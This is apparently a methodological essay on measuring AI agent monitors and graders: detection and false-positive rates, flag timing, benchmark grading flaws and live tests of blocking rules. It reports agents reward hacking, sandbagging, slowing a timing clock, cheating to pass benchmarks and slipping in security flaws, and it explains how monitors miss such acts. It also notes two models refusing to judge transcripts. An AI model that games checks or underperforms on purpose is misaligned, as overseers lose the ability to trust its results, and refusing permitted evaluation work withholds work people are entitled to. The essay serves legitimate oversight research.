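The evaluation organisation METR (2025) tested monitors on MALT, its collection of labelled agent transcripts. The monitors scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for either reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the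 sandbagging.

When METR tested monitors for reward hacking, it compared reward-hacking runs with entirely benign ones and left out runs with other kinds of bad behaviour. This made the tests easier in one respect than real monitoring, where monitors would have to score those runs too and researchers would have to decide whether flagging them was a mistake.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with two of the original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They kept the prompt close to METR's so the results would be comparable. They also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to judge the transcripts. To see how the monitors handle ordinary use, they added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

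At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking in METR's transcripts but only about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure had barely changed in a year, despite much stronger models. A likely reason is that the transcripts lack some of the evidence. Sandbagging may leave no trace in the agent's actions, and METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor reduced detection of sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR created the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to underperform and then editing mentions of the instruction out of its reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, so real sandbagging might be harder to detect.

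Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are not yet suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, because the number of false alarms grows as the threshold falls. They consider the monitors extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. That is possible because false flags and misses can be corrected for on average:

estimated base rate = (share of runs flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

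In the example at the start, the monitor flags 5.85% of runs, so the estimate is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the false positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the researchers believed the false positive rate was 5.5%, they would estimate a base rate of 0.4%, and if they believed it was 4.5%, they would estimate 1.6%. The method therefore works better for common behaviour, or for comparing periods in which the monitor and its false positive rate stay the same.

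### Why the threshold needs its own data

Researchers should choose the threshold on one set of runs and test the monitor on another. If they use the same runs for both, the threshold will fit chance features of those runs. For example, if the highest-scoring safe run in the test set scores 7, a threshold of 8 gives a false positive rate of zero on that set, but the next hundred safe runs may well include some that score 8 or 9.

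The set of runs used to choose the threshold must also be large enough. Suppose researchers have 100 safe runs and pick the threshold at which the monitor flags five of them. The monitor's real false positive rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Among 9,900 safe runs, that would mean between roughly 200 and 1,000 false flags. A paper should therefore report both the false positive rate the researchers aimed for and the rate measured on the test runs.

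The same rule applies to the choice of prompt and model. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* describes a search through many combinations, with new prompts made by merging parts of successful ones. The best monitor had an AUC of 99.3% on the data used for the search and 93.9% on a separate test set. This means it rated a safe run as more suspicious than an unsafe one in 0.7% of pairs on the first set and 6.1% on the second.

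Some of this drop may come from fitting the prompt to the data, and some from the change of task between the search (agents sabotaging their work) and the test (reward hacking in software repairs). A third set, with new runs of the original sabotage tasks, would separate the two causes. Half the runs in each set were unsafe, so neither result shows how many false alarms the monitor would produce in ordinary use.

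### Long runs and accidental detections

As Gao's calculation showed, errors on single actions add up over a run. If a monitor wrongly flags only 0.5% of safe actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a safe run of 200 actions at least once is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To flag only 5% of such runs, it could make a mistake on no more than about one safe action in 3,900.

The same errors can inflate the detection rate. Suppose an unsafe run also has 200 actions, only one of them unsafe, and the monitor catches that action half the time. The monitor will still flag about 82% of these runs, because it often flags at least one of the 199 harmless actions by mistake. Even if it never caught the unsafe action, it would flag 63% of the runs.

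If the safe runs are equally long, such a monitor flags 63% of those as well, so it does no better than chance. But if unsafe runs tend to be longer, comparing the percentages of safe and unsafe runs flagged can be misleading. With 400 actions in each unsafe run and 100 in each safe one, a monitor that made random errors at the same rate per action would flag 87% of unsafe runs and 39% of safe ones.

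Researchers can guard against this by counting a detection only if the monitor flagged an action that was part of the unsafe behaviour, and by comparing safe and unsafe runs of similar length. They can also choose the threshold from whole runs, by taking the highest action score in each safe run and setting the threshold so that only 5% of these runs exceed it. This method accounts for errors that occur together, but researchers need to repeat it if the agent's runs become longer.

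### Whether a flag comes in time

A monitor that flags an unsafe run after the damage is done may help investigators, but it can't prevent the harm. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured when monitors raised flags. They marked three steps in each unsafe run.

- The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible.
- The boundary is the step that breaks the rules.
- The last preventable step is the latest step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm.

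Suppose the server in the branch task keeps deleted branches in a recovery folder. The signal is the moment the agent writes a pattern that matches all thirty branches. The boundary is the delete command, and the last preventable step is the command that empties the recovery folder. Without the folder, the delete command would be both the boundary and the last preventable step.

The monitors checked each action before it ran, so a flag on the last preventable step still counted as in time. The table shows results for six of the monitors that Gu and colleagues compared across five test sets, with 4,033 runs in total. StepSafe 8B is their own monitor.

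| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe 8B | 78.3% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard | 67.3% | 21.5% |
| AgentDoG | 91.8% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 24.4% | 51.3% |

Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs at some point, but only 24.4% in time to prevent harm. Ignoring timing would have made the share of harm it could prevent look almost twice as large. Qwen3Guard also flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. Timing made little difference for most monitors. For 12 of the 14 in the full comparison, taking it into account changed the detection rate by at most 2.3 percentage points.

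AgentDoG and ShieldAgent appear best at preventing harm, but they also flagged most of the safe runs. A monitor that flags the first action of every run will always be in time to prevent harm. Some of the flags that Gu and colleagues credit may therefore have been right by chance, raised before there was any sign of risk.

Gu and colleagues also recorded how far each first flag was from the last preventable step, to separate well-timed flags from premature ones. The smaller version of their monitor, with 4 billion parameters, raised its first flag on that step or the one before it in 59.1% of unsafe runs. It raised the flag earlier in 19.5% of them and missed 21.3%. They regard the earlier flags as undesirable because they can stop legitimate work. This seems right if the flag came before the signal. But if the risk was already visible, a company may want an early flag, especially if a person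 needs several minutes to respond. Measuring the distance from the signal as well would distinguish the two cases.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, produced the timing labels, and a second model checked them. Gu and colleagues argue that the labels are sound because the detection rates with and without timing mostly agree. If GPT-5.6 Luna had placed the last preventable step too early, many flags would wrongly have counted as late, and the two rates would have differed. The comparison is a good check for that mistake, but it can't reveal the opposite one. If the model placed the step too late, flags raised after the harm would count as in time, and the two rates would agree even more closely. A program that checks when the data left the company, or when the file disappeared, would give firmer evidence.

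### The runs that nobody reviews

In everyday use, researchers often have labels only for the runs that the monitor flagged, because people review only those. In the example at the start, reviewers would read 585 runs and find 90 unsafe ones. They would know the precision but not the detection rate, because they would not know how many of the other 9,415 runs were unsafe.

Evaluators sometimes discover a monitor's misses by other means. METR found several obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had failed to flag. In one, the agent had slowed down the clock that timed its program, and the monitor gave the run a score of 0. Such discoveries show that a monitor misses some cases, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and the other methods missed.

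To estimate the miss rate, researchers can review a random sample of the unflagged runs and weight the results. Suppose they read all 585 flagged runs, find that 90 are unsafe, and then read 500 of the 9,415 unflagged runs. Each run in the sample represents 9,415 / 500, or about 19, unflagged runs. If one of the 500 is unsafe, the estimated number of misses is about 19, and the estimated detection rate is 90 / (90 + 19), or about 83%.

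Without the weights, the researchers would count one miss against 90 detections and report a detection rate of 99%. This mistake is easy to make when someone merges the reviewed runs into one table and forgets that reviewers read every flagged run but only a small fraction of the others.

The estimate is still rough because a single unsafe run in the sample changes it a lot. If none of the 500 sampled runs were unsafe, the estimated detection rate would be 100%, but up to about 0.6% of the unflagged runs could still be unsafe. At that upper limit, there would be 56 misses and the detection rate would be 62%.

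If the monitor's scores are informative, researchers can get a better estimate from the same amount of review by reading most of the runs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely, and a smaller share of the runs with very low scores. Each unsafe run they find counts as 1/*q* runs, where *q* is the chance that the sample would include it. For example, an unsafe run counts as fifty if reviewers read one in fifty of the runs with similar scores. Every run needs some chance of being sampled, however low its score. METR's monitor gave its lowest possible score to the run with the altered clock, so a sample limited to borderline scores would have missed it.

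### How much a rate can vary by chance

A detection rate is an estimate from a limited number of unsafe runs, and that number is often small. Suppose a monitor catches all 60 unsafe runs in a test. Its measured miss rate is zero, but a monitor that misses 5% of unsafe runs would also get through 60 of them without a miss about one time in 22:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

At the usual 95% confidence level, researchers therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%. As a rule of thumb, if there are no misses in *n* cases, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

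For results that aren't perfect, researchers can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that includes the true rate about 95% of the time. The common textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, fails for rare events, since for 60 detections out of 60 it gives a range from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. If a monitor flags a share *p* of *n* unsafe runs, the interval is

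(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

In the example at the start, the monitor caught 90 of 100 unsafe runs, so the interval for its detection rate is 83% to 94%. The interval for the false positive rate is much narrower, 4.6% to 5.4%, because it is based on 9,900 safe runs. Adding more safe runs would make a study look larger but would not improve the estimate of the detection rate.

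Published detection rates can also be uncertain. METR has 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking and describes its estimates as noisy. For a detection rate of 87% on 103 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is about 79% to 92%. If another monitor caught 83% of the same examples, that alone would be weak evidence that it is worse.

These formulas assume that each run is a separate piece of evidence, which is often false because researchers repeat the same tasks. Suppose the 60 unsafe runs come from ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the monitor reacts the same way to every attempt at a task. The test then contains only six separate cases, and even with no misses, the true miss rate on new tasks could be as high as 39%.

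In practice, attempts at the same task are similar but not identical, so the uncertainty lies somewhere between these extremes. Researchers can estimate it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws tasks at random from the test set, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the result each time. Yan and colleagues used this method for Agent-SafetyBench, where one test case could produce several flags. They resampled whole cases 2,000 times, rather than single flags, so that several flags from one case were not treated as independent evidence.

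## How is task performance measured?

The grader, which decides whether the agent completed its task, can accept a run in which the agent failed (a false pass) or reject one in which the agent succeeded (a false fail). The table shows how four common types of grader could make both mistakes on the branch task.

| Grader | What it checks | A false pass | A false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Whether the right branches are gone | The agent also changed a setting outside the check | A simulated colleague added a branch during the run |
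| Unit tests | Whether a clean-up script the agent wrote works on sample repositories | No sample contains an unmerged branch | The tests require a particular function name |
| Text matching | Whether the agent's report contains "28" | "I could not delete the 28 branches" | "I deleted twenty-eight branches" |
| Model judge | Whether the transcript meets written criteria | The judge believes a false report | The judge rejects an unusual but correct method |

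*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) documents real examples of most of these mistakes. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the final-state check covers only the parts of the computer relevant to the task, so an agent can do damage elsewhere and still pass. OSWorld also relied on live websites. When their layouts changed, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke, and one agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

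A wider check catches more side effects. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) compares an agent's changes to a database with the expected changes and counts the matching, missing and extra rows. In the branch task, deleting a colleague's branch would count as an extra change.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code produces the expected results. They accept any code that handles the cases somebody thought to include. In one SWE-bench task, the agent has to fix a charting library that fails when data points are missing, but the test covers only rows missing both x and y values. One agent's fix removed missing values from the x and y lists separately. It passed, although it stops with an error if the lists end up with different lengths. OpenAI points out that tests may also reject correct solutions, because developers often write them to confirm one specific change.

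Text matching takes little compute, but an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. Some TAU-bench tasks require the agent's reply to contain specific text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them.

Model judges can accept varied wording and unusual methods, but researchers need to check their scores against human ones. The judge in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 cases. The 95% Wilson interval for that agreement rate is 84% to 97%, so the judge might be wrong about anywhere from one run in thirty to one in six.

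### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task should test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. A broken tool that makes a task impossible violates task validity, and a unit test too weak to catch incomplete work violates outcome validity.

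The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is based on these requirements. Its items on task validity include whether the harness clears the environment between runs, whether the agent is kept from accessing the correct answers, and whether a program can solve every task automatically, which would prove that the tasks are possible. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. The remaining items cover reporting, such as whether the benchmark's developers publish uncertainty estimates and the scores of trivial agents.

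Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, weak tests overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could access the test files and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

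In 38% of TAU-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something the airline doesn't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse. The grader checks only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. This do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks.

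Suppose an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks, and researchers then apply an intervention that disables it completely. The score falls only to 38%, because an agent that does nothing still passes some of the tasks. The 22-point drop understates the effect of the intervention, since the agent no longer does any work. A disabled agent also does nothing unsafe, so the harness would record the remaining passes as safe completions.

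The drop in performance becomes visible if the researchers report the two kinds of task separately. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The other figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | Passed, no change needed (19 tasks) | Passed, change needed (31 tasks) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14 | 16 | 60% |
| Agent disabled | 19 | 0 | 38% |

Success falls from 52% to zero on the tasks that require a change. It rises from 74% to 100% on the others, because a disabled agent can't make a change that the airline forbids. Researchers can measure this effect on any benchmark by running a do-nothing agent through the grader, at almost no cost. Of the ten benchmarks in the audit, only GAIA, a collection of questions for general assistants, came with results for anything like a trivial agent.

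A better grader would also require evidence that the agent did the work. For the airline tasks, it could check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why the change was impossible.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When researchers run each task several times, they can report more than the average success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep the best one. A company whose agent serves customers will care more about pass^k, because each customer gets only one attempt.

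To estimate these chances, suppose the agent made *n* runs at a task and *c* of them succeeded. Let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Then C(*c*, *k*) of those choices contain only successes, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures, so for each task

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

For example, if four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 64% for pass^2. That shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average, while the formula above is correct on average.

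The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of their runs. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task, independently each time. The second always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Agent | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| Always succeeds on four fifths of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

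Pass^5 is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five of five attempts, averaged over tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 33% (0.8⁵), while one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^5 of 80%. Real agents fall between these two patterns. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^5 about 34%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, its pass^5 would be only 3%.

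METR normally runs each task six times, so "always" is approximate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs about half the time.

Pass^k can show a loss of reliability that the average hides. Suppose a monitor wrongly halts 5% of runs at random. The second agent in the table drops from 80% to 76% in average success, but from 80% to 62% in pass^5, because a task fails if even one of its five runs is halted. The do-nothing agent, by contrast, gets the same result every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any *k*.

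### The airline tasks under inspection

Kirgis and colleagues used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to check whether the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench were fair to the agents. They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded and more capable agents did relatively worse, a pattern that suggests a flaw in the task. They then wrote instructions for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read the transcript of a failed run, the airline's policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the benchmark caused the failure. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

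They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight without a valid reason. In eight, the instructions for the simulated customer were ambiguous. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

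Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 of the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the removed tasks was therefore only 1.6%, so the models hardly ever passed one of them in all five attempts.

The original average was also well below the do-nothing agent's 38%, so an intervention that disabled a typical one of these models would have appeared to raise its pass^5 by 17 points.

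The corrected figure may still be wrong, and is more likely to be too high than too low. The judges examined only failed runs, so they could find tasks where good work fails but not tasks where bad work passes. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and the do-nothing agent may well pass some of these.

People can also disagree about which tasks are flawed. Kirgis and colleagues considered 25 of the 50 tasks flawed, and a team at Amazon that had independently reviewed the same tasks flagged 24. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 (kappa = 0.64). The model judges found nearly all of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered flawed, but GPT-5 also flagged twelve others and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. Scanners can also miss flaws, and one in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026)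 missed more than half of the confirmed cases on several criteria.

Kirgis and colleagues also measured how often each model gave in when a customer pressed for a forbidden refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Task scores alone would not have revealed this difference, because the two models had about the same pass^5.

### Correct answers marked wrong

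Similar faults have lowered scores on other benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

Another fault affected CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable interpretation. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the developers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that had become impossible because its data was no longer online. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%.

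These errors were hard to notice when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. Many appeared only once agents were good enough to find correct solutions that the developers hadn't expected. So a grader that worked well for last year's agents may need checking again for this year's, especially on the tasks that no agent passes.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and revised 53, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors.

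### Fixes that pass the tests but that nobody would merge

A grader can work as its developers intended and still accept work that a user would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this for software fixes. In open-source projects, volunteers called maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the main version of the code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 fixes written by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

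Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even after adjustment, about half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

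Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the original problem. The opposite error, where a valid fix fails the tests, was rare. Maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them.

The adjustment may be imperfect, because some maintainers could have recognised the human fixes from the project's history and been more willing to accept them. The agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, as human developers normally do. METR believes better instructions could resolve many of the code quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

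Some newer benchmarks judge code by what a project's maintainers would merge. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge. The benchmark grades each submission with unit tests, written criteria and other checks. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro.

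An evaluation of an intervention can miss a change in the quality of the agent's work if the score stays the same. Suppose a bug is in a shared file, and a monitor stops the agent from editing that file. The agent might copy the file and fix the copy instead. The code's tests would pass with or without the monitor, but a maintainer would probably accept only the fix made without it.

### Which errors cancel in a comparison

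Researchers who test an intervention mainly need the difference between two scores, so it may seem that the grader's errors don't matter as long as both conditions use the same grader. This is partly true. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the agent really succeeds, *a* the share of failed runs that the grader wrongly passes, and *b* the share of successful runs that it wrongly fails. Then

measured score = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

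If *a* and *b* are the same in both conditions, then

measured difference = true difference × (1 − *a* − *b*).

Suppose a grader passes 20% of failed attempts (*a*) and fails 10% of successful ones (*b*), and a monitor reduces the true success rate from 60% to 50%. The measured rate also falls, from 62% to 55%, but the grader's errors make the loss appear to be seven points instead of ten.

Tasks that always fail have a similar effect. If half the tasks are impossible in both conditions, a fall from 80% to 60% on the working tasks appears as a fall from 40% to 30% overall. The absolute loss shrinks from 20 points to ten, but the relative loss is still a quarter. Tasks that always pass, such as those a do-nothing agent can solve, make both the absolute and the relative loss look too small.

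Using the same tasks in both conditions also reduces uncertainty. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller error bars than single estimates, because the models' results are correlated. Results from two versions of the same agent should be even more strongly correlated.

Grading errors stop cancelling out when the intervention changes how often the agent triggers them. Suppose the monitor in the example makes the agent give up more often on tasks where the grader accepts an empty reply. The grader then passes 40% of failed runs in the monitored condition, up from 20%. The measured score is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%, or 65%. The monitor appears to improve performance by three points, although the share of tasks the agent completes has fallen by ten points.

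Cheating can produce an error in the other direction. If a grader accepts runs in which the agent cheated, an intervention that prevents cheating will appear to reduce performance, even if the agent does the same amount of honest work. The effect could be very large. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure. Researchers should therefore decide how to score cheating before they compare runs with and without an intervention, and apply the same rule to both.

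An intervention can also cause scoring errors without changing how well the agent works. A safety warning might lead the agent to add a caution to its final answer, and a grader that requires an exact match would then reject the answer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) explains that, in interactive benchmarks, grading often starts only when the agent calls a particular tool or the simulated user ends the conversation. If a monitor halts the run before then, the harness may never check the agent's finished work.

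The grader's version must also be the same in both conditions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* applied new criteria to stored runs from tau2-bench, and also rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools. Across these changes, airline scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and telecom scores fell by as much as 82 points. Like a change of model, a grader update between the two conditions could have a larger effect on scores than the monitor. Researchers can avoid this by storing each run's final state and grading all the runs together.

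The grader can contaminate the record of what the agent did. Some graders find the correct final state by carrying out the correct actions in the same environment that the agent used. In 68% of 2,334 airline records on a public leaderboard, the list of the agent's actions also included the grader's. Anyone who counted refunds or cancellations from that list would have attributed some of the grader's to the agent.

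Researchers can check whether the grader's errors differ between conditions by having people review a random sample of passed and failed runs from each condition, without telling them which condition a run came from. The results can also be used to correct the scores. In the monitor example, the grader passes 65% of the monitored runs. Reviewers would find that about 69% of those passes were correct and that about 14% of the failed runs had actually succeeded. The corrected success rate is 0.65 × 69% + 0.35 × 14%, or 50%. The same check on the runs without the monitor would give 60%, revealing a ten-point loss that was missing from the grader's scores.

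## What does an intervention gain and cost once it can act?

Once a monitor can block actions, the agent no longer follows the path in a stored transcript. Suppose the monitor blocks the tidying agent's command to delete all thirty old branches. The agent may check which branches are merged and delete only those twenty-eight. It may send the same command again, ask the user what to do, or give up. A replay evaluation records one correct flag in every case, but a live evaluation counts deleting only the merged branches as a safe completion and giving up as a lost task.

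The damage from a wrong flag varies just as much. If the monitor blocks a harmless command, the agent may lose one step or the whole task, depending on the rule for what happens after a block.

### Denying an action and continuing

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks a tool call, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal as the result of the call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if there is no user.

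Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. If every false positive ended the session and the errors were independent, a session with 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of ending that way (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Anthropic says that under the actual rule, the agent only has to retry once after a false positive, because it usually finds another way.

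But errors on repeated attempts at the same step are unlikely to be independent, since the classifier's input is nearly the same each time. If it wrongly classifies deleting merged branches as unauthorised by the user, it will probably block the second and third attempts too. An agent running without a user then fails the whole task.

This matters for evaluations because they usually run without a person available to approve commands. If the harness ends every run that reaches the limit, the intervention appears to disrupt more work than it would for a user who could approve the command in a few seconds. If the harness approves the command automatically, the intervention may look less safe than it is. Researchers can make this choice visible by reporting how many runs reached the limit.

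Retries also affect how much harm a monitor prevents. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attempts at an unsafe action, and the agent repeats the attempt until it succeeds or a third block ends the run. The monitor appears to prevent 80% of the harm on stored runs with one attempt each, but it prevents only 51% (0.8³) in live runs if its errors are independent.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) has a different rule for deadlocks. Its controller can override the agent's choice of next action, but it hands control back when it proposes the same override three times in a row. This keeps the run going, but it also lets the agent do what it would have done without the controller. A paper should therefore describe its rule for repeated blocks as part of the intervention.

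### What stored runs can settle

Live evaluations are expensive, so it is useful to know which questions stored runs can answer. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, apply a proposed blocking rule to each stored run, up to the first step where the rule would change what happened. There are three possibilities:

- If the rule never intervenes, the stored outcome still holds.
- If the rule ends the run, the record up to that point still holds, and the company has to decide how to count a stopped run.
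- If the rule refuses an action and lets the agent continue, the stored run contains no evidence of what the agent would do next.

In the second case, where *SafeMCP* also relies on stored runs, the transcript must record when any harm occurred. Suppose a rule ends a run at any action with a risk score above 0.94, and a run has four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The rule would end this run at the third action, preventing harm from the fourth action but not from the second. If the transcript records only that harm occurred, evaluators cannot tell whether the rule would have prevented it. With step-by-step records of harm, Zhao and colleagues could conclude from 300 stored runs that a stopping rule would keep the harm rate at or below 6.4%. Without those records, the lowest upper limit they could establish was 15.9%.

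The third case uses 7,200 runs of an agent working in a practice computer system without any blocking. Two rules were considered, both of which would refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. The lenient rule would intervene in 14% of the runs and the strict rule in 41%. The table shows several estimates of how often the agent would break the system's safety policy under each rule, followed by the live result.

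| Method | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stored runs alone, full range of possibilities | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Treat each refusal as the end of the run | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Delete refused actions and keep the rest of the run | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Rerun from the point of refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live evaluation | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Treating each refusal as the end of the run gives the lowest possible estimate of harm, because it leaves out any harm the agent does afterward. Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a rule only if harm was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. The lenient rule meets the harm limit if refusals end the run but exceeds it in live use, so relying on the lower estimate would have led to a wrong decision.

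Rerunning from the point of refusal gave much closer estimates, which were too low by less than one percentage point. The harness had saved the state of the system before every high-scoring action, so the researchers could restore that state, refuse the action and let the agent carry on. The reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both rules live.

The method works only if nothing except the rule changes and the agent doesn't know about the rule in advance. When Zhao and colleagues announced a blocking rule in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 runs ended early, more than predicted from the stored runs. The method is also hard to apply to a new model. The one they tried reproduced none of 99 stored runs.

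A guardrail can also do better offline than live simply because the offline test is easier. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's guardrail did well offline but prevented little harm in live runs. Only 58 of the 324 offline actions came from the modified tasks on which they later tested it live, and it classified just half of these correctly. Most of the offline actions were easier, so the poor live result was predictable.

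### A monitor that checks one action at a time

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions live on teams of agents. In one test, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed bugs in a shared software project, and the researchers compromised one so that it tried to slip security flaws into the code.

The monitor, GPT-5 Nano, read one message or tool call at a time, without the earlier conversation. It gave each a score from 0 (clearly harmless) to 1 (clearly malicious) and a short justification. If the score reached the threshold, the harness either removed the message or blocked the tool call and told the agent it had done so.

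The researchers tried three thresholds, each on the same 50 task instances. They measured harm with the compromised agent and useful work without it.

| Threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed, no attack | Harmless actions blocked, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 55.5% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 59.5% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 58.0% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 52.0% | 27 |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks. The agents generally recovered by trying another approach, and the share of bugs they fixed fell by 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial drop.

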